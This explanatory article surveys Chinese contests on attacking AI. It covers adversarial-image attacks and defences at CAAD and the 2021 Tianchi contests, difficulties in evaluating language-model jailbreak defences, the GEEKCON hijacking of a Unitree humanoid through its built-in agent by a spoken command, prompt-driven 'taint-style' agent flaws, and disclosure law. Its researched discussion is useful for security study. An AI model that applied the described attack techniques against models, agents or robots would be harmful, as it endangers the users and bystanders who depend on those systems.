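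For CAAD, the team put smoothing blocks throughout a related network, ResNeXt-101, and submitted that single model. It scored 50.6 per cent against all 48 attackers, 9.8 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. These figures come from the team's paper; GeekPwn's list confirms the ranking but gives no scores. The scoring rule closely resembles Athalye and colleagues' recommendation that year to count only the most successful attack on each image.

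Xie and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the winning model, with ε at 16. The model classified 56.0 per cent of the images correctly after 10 attack steps and 40.4 per cent after 100. These figures somewhat overstate the model's robustness because the attacks were targeted.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A ResNet-152 with four smoothing blocks classified 79.1 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly after ordinary training but only 65.3 per cent after adversarial training, which is about one more error in every seven photographs.

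### A later attack on the winning models

The team released its trained models, so others could attack them with full knowledge of how they worked. Wang, Li and colleagues did this in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020), using a method borrowed from physics. They treat the altered image as a puck sliding over a surface whose height depends on the loss. The puck keeps some momentum from earlier slopes, and its step size adapts to recent gradients. After each slide, a random test determines whether the search keeps the new image or returns to the previous one. The search therefore produces a series of adversarial images instead of one.

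The table gives the share of images on which each white-box attack, with ε at 16, made the ResNeXt-101 model with smoothing blocks produce a chosen wrong label.

| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard step-by-step attack | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| The same attack with momentum | 3.4% | 23.8% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 17.5% | 36.4% |

The new method's main advantage is speed. After 10 steps it succeeds three and a half times as often as the standard attack, but after 100 steps its lead is less than five percentage points. It didn't break the defence as Athalye and his colleagues broke the denoiser and the random resizing. Adding momentum made the standard attack less effective in this test, where the attacker had the model itself, because momentum mainly helps attacks transfer to other models.

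None of these figures can be compared with the 50.6 per cent from the contest, because they count only images that received one particular label and leave out all other mistakes. Under the standard 100-step attack, Xie and colleagues' accuracy was 40.4 per cent and the attack's success rate was 31.6 per cent, so the model got roughly 28 per cent of images wrong in some other way.

Wang and colleagues also attacked commercial celebrity-recognition services, using ten pairs of faces. The method from GeekPwn's contest, which pulls one face's features towards another's, fooled Clarifai's service on three pairs and Amazon's and Microsoft's on none. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fooled Clarifai's on eight pairs, Amazon's on two and Microsoft's on one, under a stricter rule that every image in a series had to work. IYSWIM's 2018 success against Amazon was evidently hard to repeat, although Amazon may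 have changed its model in between.

### The two-bit defence

CAAD's overall winners, Sharma, Le and Alzantot, came third in defence with a much simpler idea. A computer stores each pixel value from 0 to 255 as eight binary digits, or bits. Their program kept the two most significant bits and discarded the other six, which leaves only four possible values:

| Original value | Value after the defence |
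|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0 |
| 64–127 | 64 |
| 128–191 | 128 |
| 192–255 | 192 |

Sharma and colleagues reasoned that keeping only two bits of each pixel value would remove the perturbation, since no value could change by more than 32. The program then passed the coarsened image to five published adversarially trained models.

This is wrong. Each bin is 64 wide, so every value in the two middle bins is within 32 steps of a neighbouring bin. In the bin from 64 to 127, for example, lowering any value from 64 to 95 by 32 moves it into the bin below, and raising any value from 96 to 127 by 32 moves it into the bin above. Only the values from 0 to 31 and from 224 to 255, a quarter of the scale, are safe, because they have a neighbouring bin on only one side and are more than 32 steps from it.

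When a value does cross a threshold, the defence makes the change larger. Nobody would see a value rise from 127 to 128, but the defence turns that one-step change into a jump from 64 to 128.

Even an attacker who doesn't know about the bins loses little. If pixel values are spread evenly over the scale and the attacker raises all of them by 32, three in eight cross an edge and move by 64, while the rest don't move. The average shift is 3/8 × 64 = 24, compared with about 30 without the defence, because values near the top of the scale can't rise by the full 32. Coarsening therefore scatters fine noise but leaves much of a broad pattern in place. This probably helps explain the result of the team's own non-targeted attack, which draws jigsaw-like shapes over the picture.

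The table gives the accuracy of three versions of the defence on the 1,000 practice images.

| Images | Two bits | With random noise | With noise and the jigsaw rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| One-step attack | 73.3% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Momentum attack | 39.6% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| The team's own trained network | 2.0% | 23.8% | 42.0% |

Adding mild random noise to each image raised accuracy against the team's own attack from 2.0 to 23.8 per cent, but reduced accuracy somewhat on unaltered and weakly attacked images. The last improvement was to have the program give the classifiers' second choice whenever their top answer was "jigsaw puzzle".

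The rule did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered images. But it did nothing against the momentum attack and would have done nothing against a trained network that pushed classifiers towards some other label. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gain was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. In the contest, the defence scored below 10 per cent.

Athalye and colleagues had already found a way around this kind of coarsening too. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which stops an ordinary white-box attack. They rounded the image when computing the classifier's output but ignored the rounding when computing the gradient, and the attack worked again.

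TSAIL had also tuned its defence to known attacks, although less narrowly, by training the denoiser on images generated by 14 of them. Adversarial training uses known attacks too, but it generates new images against the model's current weights throughout training, so learning to resist only earlier images is of little use. But Kurakin and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail against a large change to the background.

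### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Progress after CAAD was slow. In 2019 Qin and colleagues set a robustness record on ImageNet by adding γ, their measure of jaggedness, to the training loss as a penalty. Training was five times as fast as adversarial training, and their model classified 47 per cent of images correctly under a strong white-box attack that counted any wrong label as a success. The attack's perturbation budget was 4, an eighth of CAAD's.

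Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Position* (2025) that robustness to small pixel changes remains "largely unsolved to this day". Their co-author Nicholas Carlini helped break the denoiser and the random resizing in 2018. The paper calls such robustness a toy problem because researchers chose it for being easy to define and measure. It argues that the field has made its task harder by moving on to large language models.

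The organisers of an image contest can check automatically whether a change stays within ε and whether the label is wrong, but neither check has a good equivalent for language models. Attackers may write any text, and in some settings they may also retrain the model. An attack usually counts as successful if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses.

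Finding the strongest attack is also harder for language models than for image models, because a word can't be shifted slightly in the direction of the gradient as a pixel value can. People still find better attacks on language models than automated searches do. Defenders therefore lack the worst-case examples that adversarial training depends on. Many of them train on attacks that have already succeeded, add a separate filter or alter the input at random. Later tests have shown that some of the original evaluations overstated how well these defences work.

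Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without saying so. A researcher who repeats an attack on a commercial language model may therefore be testing a different system. Xie and colleagues could run the 2017 attacks on the 2017 winner a year later because both teams' programs were public and unchanged.

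## Which other Chinese contests took up attacks on AI, and how have the targets changed?

In 2021 the internet company Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran two contests on attacking image classifiers. In one, contestants could see the internals of the defended models, which CAAD had kept hidden. In the other, the organisers dropped the limit on how far a pixel value could change and had people judge the altered pictures. By 2025 contestants in China were hacking robots that had language models built in, and a year later some contests had AI programs do the hacking.

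### White-box attacks on defended models

The white-box contest was part of CVPR 2021, a major computer-vision conference. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) came first out of 1,681 teams and describe their method in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They wanted to measure how many images a defended model still classifies correctly under the strongest possible attack.

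Attacks of this kind usually restart many times, because a search that gets stuck from one starting point may succeed from another. One existing method picks a random number between −1 and 1 for every label at each restart. If w is this list of numbers and f(x) is the list of the model's logits, the attack first moves the image so as to increase

w · f(x)

and only then starts looking for a wrong answer. Suppose the picture shows a panda. A list with −0.9 for "panda" and +0.7 for "gibbon" gives the attack a head start, because increasing w · f(x) tends to lower the panda's score and raise the gibbon's. A list with the signs reversed sends the image the wrong way first.

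Liu and colleagues examined the lists behind successful attacks on 11 defended models and found that the lists were biased differently for each model. The number for the correct label was usually negative on some models, as expected, but usually positive on others, possibly because those defences distort the gradient. The winning program therefore chooses its first lists at random, records which ones worked, and biases later lists in the same direction.

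The program also gives up on difficult images. It measures how close each one is to fooling the model by the margin, which is the highest logit of any wrong label minus the logit of the correct one. If "panda" has 9 and "gibbon" has 7, the margin is −2, and the attack succeeds once the margin rises above zero. At the start of each restart the program ranks the images by margin and abandons a share of those at the bottom:

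φ + r · ι

Here r is the restart number, φ is the initial share and ι is the increase per restart. If φ and ι are both 10 per cent, the program abandons 30 per cent of the images when r is 2. Each remaining image gets more attack steps.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on nearly 50 defended models. Compared with existing methods, it left every model with lower accuracy and needed about a tenth as many steps on average. Abandoning difficult images makes sense for an attacker who wants to fool a model on as many images as possible with limited computation, but it would be useless to a thief who has to pass as one particular account holder.

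### Letting people judge the pictures

An attacker outside a contest has no reason to keep every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, argue that the greater threat comes from large, visible changes that don't stop people from recognising the object. Earlier researchers had fooled classifiers by recolouring parts of a photograph or adding motion blur. Dong Yinpeng, Pang Tianyu and Zhu Jun of TSAIL were co-authors of the paper.

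The contest ran on Tianchi, Alibaba's competition platform. The organisers chose 15,000 ImageNet photographs, 15 for each label, that the target models classified correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. Any wrong label counted as a success. Contestants did not know the target models and had to rely on attacks transferring from other models, as at CAAD. As a mild defence, the organisers blurred and padded every image before classifying it. They switched to larger models for the second stage, which lasted seven days. About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. The white-box contest's 1,681 teams may include many that registered but never submitted.

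A computer scored the first two stages with the formula

S = 100 × S_ASR × S_FID × S_LPIPS

S_ASR is the attack success rate. The other two factors come from standard measures of image similarity. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the altered images with those of the originals, and LPIPS compares each altered image with its own original, using the features that a neural network extracts from them. The organisers converted both to a scale on which 1 is best:

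S_FID = √(1 − FID/200)

S_LPIPS = √(1 − 2 · (LPIPS − 0.2))

They treated any FID above 200 as 200, and kept LPIPS between 0.2 and 0.7. A team with a success rate of 90 per cent, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3 would therefore score

100 × 0.9 × 0.87 × 0.89 ≈ 70

LPIPS was mainly meant to stop contestants from submitting other pictures found online. Such pictures would easily fool the classifier, but they differ so much from the originals that the third factor would fall towards zero.

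Only people's judgements counted in the final. The ten teams with the best machine scores and ten that experts had picked from lower in the ranking submitted their programs, which the organisers ran on 5,000 secret photographs. Five people then compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought it no longer showed the same thing, it earned nothing. Otherwise it earned q/5 points, where q is the average of the five quality ratings. This could have required up to 500,000 comparisons.

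The paper prints the quality scale backwards, with 1 for the best images and 5 for the worst, which would have given the worst images the most points. The judges presumably used 5 for the best, because the winning team treats 5 as the highest possible average.

The final scores also show how the teams earned their points, since a team's score equals 1,000 times its success rate times its average quality. Not every team reports both figures, but the missing ones can often be calculated.

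| Team | From | Images that fooled the target | Average quality (out of 5) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | Peking University, University of Waterloo | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | Tsinghua University | 92–100% | 2.1–2.3 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | Beijing Institute of Technology, Guangzhou University | – | – | 1,861 |
| Advers | Beihang University, KAIST | 95% | 1.9 | 1,816 |
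| fangzheng00 | Army Engineering University of the PLA | 78% | 2.3 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv must have fooled the target on at least 92 per cent of the images, because its average quality can't have been higher than the 2.3 that AdvRandom gives for the runner-up. This holds whether "runner-up" means the team in second place or the team with the second-best pictures. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to the good visual quality of its pictures, but these figures suggest that it owed more to its success rate.

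Advers had the second-highest success rate but came fourth because human judges rated its images poorly. It had done better on the automatic measures in the second stage, where S_FID and S_LPIPS together came to 0.83 for Advers and 0.75 for GoodAdv, but the judges later preferred GoodAdv's images. The teams may have changed their programs between the two evaluations. If they didn't, the formula was a poor guide to which images people would accept.

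### What the teams did without a pixel limit

AdvRandom looked for the smallest change that would work on each photograph. It built the attack on eight surrogate models and tested it on eight others. It raised the perturbation budget from 4 through 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 until the second group gave the correct label a probability of less than 1 per cent. At CAAD, teams could use the full 32 on every image without penalty. AdvRandom's attack combined momentum, random resizing and smoothing, as CAAD's winning targeted attack had done in 2018.

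GoodAdv worked with the frequencies of the image. Its program used a Fourier transform, F, to split the photograph into broad patches and fine grain, multiplied each component by an adjustable number from a grid W, and turned the result back into a picture:

x′ = F⁻¹(W · F(x))

The program used the gradient to adjust W, taking larger steps for the fine grain, which people notice less. CAAD's winners had done the opposite by smoothing their gradients. The program used the same grid for red, green and blue, because uneven changes would have tinted the picture. GoodAdv fooled the target on only 46 per cent of the images in the first stage, perhaps because the organisers' blur removed some of the grain.

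DemiguiseWoo added two terms to its loss to penalise visible differences from the original, and weakened the attack along the edges of objects. It took 45 steps of 0.36 and five of 0.072, so no pixel value could change by more than about 16.6. Advers limited changes to 32 and dropped momentum because it made the changes easier to see. Instead, it averaged the gradient over nine random transformations of the picture at each step. fangzheng00 limited changes to 16 and rotated the image by up to 30 degrees in either direction while computing the gradient.

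Four of the top five teams therefore limited their pixel changes, although the contest set no limit. None of the five recoloured an object or put a sticker on it. Advers had tried many other methods in the first stage and found that small pixel changes earned a higher machine score. The human judges also saw the original beside each altered picture and rated how much the quality had suffered, which favours attacks that change little. The scoring would have been closer to the threat that Chen and colleagues describe if the judges had seen only the altered picture, since people who come across a doctored photograph rarely have the original for comparison.

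Dropping the limit matters more to a defender, because without ε, adversarial training has no defined set of changes to search. A defender can still train on recoloured or blurred images, but an attacker can then choose a different change that people would accept.

### Language models and robots

China's national computer emergency team organised a public test of AI products in 2025. GEEKCON's contestants attacked devices that year. Success was easier to judge than it is for a language model's text, because it is clear whether a robot obeys its owner.

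The organisers held a contest on drones and robots at the Shanghai event in 2025, and GEEKCON lists a special award for Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai, who used several unknown flaws to take over a robot remotely. According to Fanatical Futurist's *cascading chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the robot was a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200). Qu and Xu took control of it with a spoken command that exploited a flaw in its built-in agent, a language model that can take actions, and then used the robot to infect others. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* also links the demonstration to GEEKCON and mentions wireless connections as a second way in.

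The organisers' description doesn't mention a language model, so it is hard to tell how much of this was an attack on AI. The spoken command may have caused the model to do something it should have refused, or the flaw may have been in the software that carried out the model's output. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a later conference talk on hacking humanoid robots, Qu included a "jailbreak", meaning a way to make a model ignore its restrictions. But he listed weaknesses in the robots' radios and cloud services as well as in their agents.

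In a demonstration for Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and on his command it rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. His colleague Xiao explained that the hacker first gains remote access, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. The second step doesn't involve AI, but it makes the attack far more serious than one that causes a photograph to be mislabeled.

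Qu and Xu work for DARKNAVY, the company that runs GEEKCON, so their award is weaker evidence of interest among outside hackers than an entry from another company or a university would be.

Researchers from outside DARKNAVY also took part. Liu Fengyu, a doctoral student at Fudan University, gave a talk on "taint-style" flaws in agents, where text from an untrusted person reaches a sensitive operation without a proper check. For example, if an agent answers questions about a spreadsheet by writing and running a short program, an attacker could phrase a question so that the program also reads private files. Liu searched for such flaws with directed fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs, in this case prompts, and steers them towards a chosen part of the code. As with tyy's attack on the face-recognition door, the maker can fix the flaw by correcting the software around the model. But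 this attack goes through the model, which has to turn the prompt into something dangerous.

Agents have become targets at academic contests too. In 2026 the international AI conference IJCAI included a challenge on attacking and defending OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The challenge had two test phases in May and June.

### When AI does the hacking

GeekPwn's 2017 category "AI PWN" was for attacks in which human hackers used AI as a tool. By 2026 the organisers were asking whether human hackers were still necessary, and they gave that year's GEEKCON the theme "humanity's last hacking contest?" Wang Qi said the event had nearly not taken place because AI had developed so fast that it had almost replaced human hackers, according to *GEEKCON 2026 上海站闭幕* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

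The programme included an "AI hacker extreme challenge", a debate on AI hackers, and an item called "From Prompt to Torque", whose title suggests an attack that uses a text instruction to make a machine move. IT之家 gives no results for these items. But the two attacks it describes in detail exploited ordinary software flaws. In the challenge that led to the police complaint, an anonymous contestant took over a drone and got past a no-fly zone that the judges had set up. Another contestant used a link to hijack a banking app, so that money the phone's owner sent to friends and family went to the contestant, who could also change the amount.

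Wang's question was good publicity, but his company also had direct experience of what AI could do. In August 2026 DoGNAVY, a system that DARKNAVY developed with a Chinese AI research institute, passed 90.8 per cent of the tests in CyberGym, according to IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026). That put it third in the world and first among open-source systems. CyberGym mainly tests whether an AI system can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, so the score shows that AI can handle much of the technical work that comes after a flaw has been found. It does not show how much of the work of GEEKCON's contestants DoGNAVY could do, because they have to find unknown flaws.

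In the final of a Hong Kong contest that month, AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a simulated environment. *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (千龙网, 2026) reports that 290 teams from China and abroad entered the contest, the first AI Cybersecurity Challenge. They solved problems online in July, and 40 teams reached the final on 23 August, where they designed and deployed the agents. The organisers were the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a local association of cybersecurity professionals and China Mobile Hong Kong.

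| Contest | Organisers | Target | Means of attack | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAD, 2018 (online attack tracks) | GeekPwn, with researchers from Google Brain and Berkeley | Hidden image classifiers | Transfer from surrogates | Wrong labels, within a pixel limit |
| White-box contest, 2021 | Alibaba and Tsinghua | Defended image classifiers | Full knowledge of the models | Wrong labels, within a pixel limit |
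| Unrestricted contest, 2021 | Alibaba and Tsinghua | Hidden image classifiers | Transfer from surrogates | Wrong labels, weighted by human ratings |
| GEEKCON robot challenge, 2025 | DARKNAVY | A humanoid robot with a built-in agent | A spoken command and software flaws | Control of the robot |
| Hong Kong final, 2026 | Government bodies, a professional association and a telecoms company | A simulated network | The teams' own AI agents | Vulnerabilities found |

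The Hong Kong final resembled CAAD more than GEEKCON in that contestants built programs to carry out the attacks. But CAAD's programs attacked other AI models, whereas the Hong Kong agents looked for flaws in computer networks, so a team could do well in Hong Kong without knowing how to fool a classifier or manipulate a language model. The contest's stated purpose was to explore the use of AI in defending networks, although the same agents could help an attacker. 千龙网's report gives no scores or winners, so it doesn't show how capable the agents were.

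In 2026, the Tianfu Cup, another Chinese hacking contest, both listed AI tools among its targets and had a separate track for agents that find flaws, according to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*.

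## What may contestants attack, and who may stop them?

Chinese teams dominated the hacking contest Pwn2Own in 2017 but stopped competing before the March 2018 event. Brian Gorenc, who ran it for the Zero Day Initiative, told the news site CyberScoop that regulatory changes in some countries barred people from entering such contests. The Chinese authorities do not seem to have published an order, so the exact scope of the restriction is unclear. The first Tianfu Cup opened in Chengdu in November 2018, with similar targets and large prizes.

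Tsinghua's TSAIL team still competed abroad after the restriction, winning GeekPwn's live contest in Las Vegas in August 2018. Officials may have overlooked that contest, but they also had less reason to worry about it than about Pwn2Own, where winners give a foreign company a working attack on an unknown flaw in a widely used product. TSAIL produced altered photographs, using techniques its members had mostly published already.

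### The 2021 rules

Since 1 September 2021, China has had detailed rules on what people may do with software flaws they find. The industry ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued them jointly. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, written by Duan and Xie for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, summarises the rules. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still lists them among the laws in force.

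A 2019 draft, translated into English in DigiChina's *Translation*, explicitly covered anyone "hosting related competitions". The final rules cover contests too, because they apply to everyone who discovers, collects or publishes flaws, and they list contests as one way of making a flaw public.

A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it immediately and report it to the industry ministry's database within two days. It must also fix the flaw "in a timely manner", but the rules set no deadline. The rules encourage ordinary finders to notify the maker and the official databases, but don't require them to tell the government.

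The limits on publication are stricter. Contestants and organisers may not publish a flaw before the maker has acted to fix it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw with the maker and report it to the industry and police ministries, which decide whether it can be published early. They may not exaggerate the danger or release tools made specifically to exploit flaws. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw.

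They also may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker. This seems to rule out Pwn2Own even without a travel restriction, because contestants there give their flaws to the Zero Day Initiative, which is seldom the maker of the product they attack. GEEKCON avoids the problem by reporting flaws to the makers.

A person or organisation that breaks the publication rules first receives a warning and an order to stop. If they refuse, or if the consequences are serious, an organisation can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the authorities can suspend its business or close its website. Makers that fail in their duties can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. These figures date from 2021, and according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, legislators have since raised the maximum fines for some offences under the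 parent law, so the current amounts may be higher.

The industry ministry has continued to tighten the system. On 10 November 2026, its database and 18 platforms that collect flaws from researchers signed an 18-article code of conduct. 第一财经's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026) reports that the code covers how platforms register with the government, manage users, run events and publish flaws. The signatories include 360 and Alibaba Cloud, according to IT之家's *360、阿里云等首批 18 家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026). The signing came 17 days after the trouble at GEEKCON, but neither outlet connects the two.

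### Do the findings reach state agencies?

Because of the two-day deadline, a flaw shown at GEEKCON can reach the government even if the organisers tell only the maker. If they report it to a Chinese company on a Monday, the ministry should have it by Wednesday, probably before customers have a fix. International industry associations had asked the ministry to follow established international standards for disclosure instead (DIGITALEUROPE, *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation*, 2019).

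The state's use of such reports is harder to establish. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Cary and Del Rosso argue that China uses the system to turn software flaws into weapons. They traced the reports from the industry ministry to other bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. This shows that those bodies have access to the reports, which is weaker evidence than catching an agency using a particular flaw. The French security company Intrinsec also treats flaws as a strategic resource for China in *China : Vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), but includes a separate section qualifying the regulation's impact.

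The best-known case of a contest exploit being used in a real attack predates the rules. At the first Tianfu Cup, Qixun Zhao of 360 won $200,000 for taking over an iPhone remotely. Apple fixed the flaws about two months later. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers working for the Chinese government had used the same exploit in the meantime to spy on Uyghurs, and that American officials had concluded this after comparing Zhao's exploit with the one used in the spying. Zhao denied any involvement.

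In *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024), Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, links Chinese hacking contests and reward programmes to the state's offensive operations. Jamie MacColl of the British think tank RUSI told Newsweek that contests and cash prizes attract hackers whose "libertarian streak" would otherwise make them less willing to work with the Communist Party or the military.

None of this evidence shows an agency using a flaw from GeekPwn or GEEKCON. The organisers say in their defence that they share the details only with the maker. That addresses the charge that they teach the audience to hack, but not the concern about the state, because the maker's legal duty begins when the organisers tell it about the flaw.

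### Is a fooled model a vulnerability?

The 2021 rules cover hardware and software products, and Duan and Xie's summary does not mention machine learning. Some attacks on AI products still fall under the rules, such as tyy's attack on the face-recognition door, which exploited a fixable error. If the door's maker had bought the faulty code from another company, the rules would now require the maker to notify that supplier.

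The main duties are harder to apply to IYSWIM's attack on Amazon's celebrity recognition, because it exploited no programming error. The table compares how they would apply to each kind of attack.

| Duty | Changing a door lock's face records | Fooling a face recogniser with an altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the flaw | Repeat the steps and see whether the door opens | Submit the photo again, though one success gives no success rate |
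| Fix it | Correct the program and send an update | Retrain the model, which may make the attack harder but seldom ends it |
| Notify others in the supply chain | Tell the supplier of the code and affected customers | Other makers may have the same weakness without any business connection |
| Wait for a fix before publishing | Wait for the update | No clear date on which the problem ends |
| Release no attack tools | Keep the program that changes the records private | Defenders need the attack program to train and test their own models |

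If a model's tendency to misread altered images counts as a vulnerability, the ban on publishing before a fix could last indefinitely, because researchers still have no complete fix. A more lenient reading would allow publication once the maker has taken some measure, such as retraining the model, even if the attack still works. If the weakness does not count as a vulnerability, the maker has no duty to report or fix it, and a contestant could immediately publish a picture that unlocks someone's phone.

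In practice, researchers in China freely publish general attack methods, such as the audio attack of July 2026. CAAD would probably have been safe too, since its online targets were not products on sale. An attack on a particular company's face lock is less clearly safe, because it affects a product people rely on.

The ban on telling foreigners about undisclosed weaknesses is also hard to apply when an attack transfers from one model to another. If a team in Shanghai prints a pattern that defeats both a Chinese face lock and an American one, the team may report the American lock's weakness to its maker. But the same pattern reveals an undisclosed weakness in the Chinese lock, which the team may not share with a foreign company that did not make that lock. With an ordinary programming error, the team could usually describe one product's flaw without revealing another's. The rules do not resolve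 this conflict or include a procedure for warning every maker whose model might share a weakness.

Products with built-in language models can have both sorts of problem. The rules would cover a flaw in the wireless software of the Unitree robot from GEEKCON's 2025 event, but they might not cover a sentence that makes the robot's language model ignore a restriction, even if both give an attacker control of the robot.

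### The interruption of 24 October 2026

The 2021 rules mostly concern what people do with a flaw after finding it. The dispute at GEEKCON's Shanghai event on 24 October 2026 was over whether contestants could demonstrate a flaw at all.

The organisers supplied a popular consumer drone for the challenge. Drones of this kind check their position by satellite and will not take off in a no-fly zone. The judges locked the drone by transmitting false GPS signals that put its calculated position inside such a zone. The contestant then had to use a previously unknown flaw to take full control of the drone without touching it and make it take off despite the restriction. These details come from rules that audience members photographed and posted, according to *GeekCon 無人機破解賽傳遭廠商報警 選手裁判遭帶走調查* (arthur, 2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

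Tan Xiaosheng, formerly of 360, wrote that day that a drone maker with a very high market share had reported "us" to the police for inciting people to crack drones. The word "us" suggests that he was involved in the event, and so had direct knowledge but wasn't a neutral witness. A technology blogger who posts as 开心鸭, quoted by 凤凰网, wrote that the complaint came halfway through the event, and that participants and judges were led away and the activities stopped.

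A video from the venue confirms that there was a serious confrontation, but it does not establish who called the police or what officers did. In it, Wang Qi swears at whoever made the complaint and demands that the person come forward. Wang says the event could be shut down at any time and asks for whose benefit the hackers find flaws.

The organisers announced that evening that the event had closed. Their account, as IT之家 reported it the next day, describes the drone challenge as a success and does not mention the police, so it is unclear whether the drone took off before or after the interruption. The blogger says the whole event was halted, while arthur mentions only a halt to the drone session.

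By 27 October the police had made no public statement, according to arthur, and nobody had confirmed the complainant's identity. Some people on social media named a company, but 凤凰网 described this as uncertain. None of the accounts specifies how many people were led away, how long the police kept them or whether anyone faced charges. It was also unknown whether the maker had agreed to the test, which models had the flaw and whether a fix existed.

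### Flight limits and the criminal law

The complaint came at a bad time for the organisers, twelve days after the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau warned that cracking a drone's flight-control system can be a crime under Article 285 of the Criminal Law, which covers illegal control of a computer system. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison, and especially serious ones three to seven. The notice, reprinted by 中国网 (2026) in *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手*, gave the example of a man in Shenzhen named Hu, who had removed the height limits and no-fly zones from drones and sold them online, earning more than 20,000 yuan. In June 2026 a court sentenced him to eight months in prison and fined him 5,000 yuan.

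Hu's case resembles the GEEKCON challenge in the technical step that mattered most. The drones he altered were presumably his own stock, so owning the device may not be a complete defence. But he sold the altered drones to the public, and some then flew illegally high, whereas GEEKCON's contestant worked on one drone on a stage and the organisers withheld the method. Article 285 requires serious circumstances, and a court might well find none in the GEEKCON challenge. As arthur points out, neither a complaint to the police nor the label "white hat" (a hacker who looks for flaws to get them fixed) settles whether the challenge was legal.

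The makers have a reasonable case for protecting the limits. On 2 June 2026, Shenzhen's airport reported an unidentified drone in its protected airspace, and police found that an estate agent was using it to photograph properties. In July, Shenzhen police detained a man who had flown unregistered drones at up to 300 metres, above the 120-metre limit. *深圳公安连查多起无人机违规飞行，全链条重拳整治“黑飞”* (南方都市报, 2026) describes these and several similar cases. A drone near a runway endangers people who never agreed to take part in a security test. A maker that learns of a public attack on its no-fly system may therefore feel obliged to act before there is a fix.

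In most of the Shenzhen cases, however, pilots flew uncracked drones without permission. The limits in the software reduce the danger but don't remove it, and keeping a flaw secret doesn't strengthen those limits. In August 2026 the Ministry of State Security warned that attackers using foreign internet addresses had exploited flaws in a large Chinese company's drone-inspection platform, bypassed its login and read its flight logs, according to Global Times' *China’s MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones* (2026). The warning supports both the makers' argument that drone flaws are dangerous and the researchers' argument that somebody else may find them first.

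The researchers' main objection is that complaints to the police discourage people from reporting flaws. 开心鸭 predicted that hackers would stop reporting flaws to this maker and would either sell them on the black market or keep them to themselves. This is plausible, since a hacker who reports a flaw has to reveal that they broke into the product. It is still only a prediction, as arthur notes, and nobody has published figures showing that reports to drone makers have fallen. The effect would probably depend on what happened to the people the police questioned, since a short interview would deter fewer researchers than a prosecution.

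The design of the challenge made the conflict worse. Taking control of the drone would already have shown a serious flaw, but the rules also required the contestant to defeat the no-fly restriction, which the police had just described as a crime. Wang had set a similar condition for the SUV in 2023. A dramatic ending shows the audience why a flaw matters, but the organisers could have shown much the same thing by making the drone turn its lights on or by testing it in a sealed room with the maker's consent. 凤凰网 notes that some companies already discuss the tests with the organisers beforehand, attend the event and fix the flaws afterwards.

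### Who pays for the contest?

凤凰网's list of the 2026 sponsors includes the phone makers Huawei, Honor, vivo, Xiaomi (through its security division) and OPPO, as well as Meituan, Ant Group, Tencent Security, JD.com, ByteDance and Baidu Security. Huawei was also a special partner for the evening programme. The list includes no specialist drone maker, although it may be incomplete.

This gives the organisers a reason to choose targets whose makers don't pay them, since a sponsor might withdraw its money if contestants embarrassed it. The complaint over the drone is consistent with this bias, but one case isn't enough to establish it. The drone may simply have been an interesting target, and contestants have also hacked phones, including models from three Android brands in 2019. The 2026 programme also included attacks on a banking app and another major app.

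Some companies want contestants to attack their products. Wang told Sixth Tone that the security chief of a large technology company once asked him to include its devices, hoping that a successful hack would make the executives take security more seriously. A sponsor's security team can therefore gain from a public failure that its marketing department would rather avoid. This incentive could also steer the contest towards flaws that help a team argue for a larger budget.

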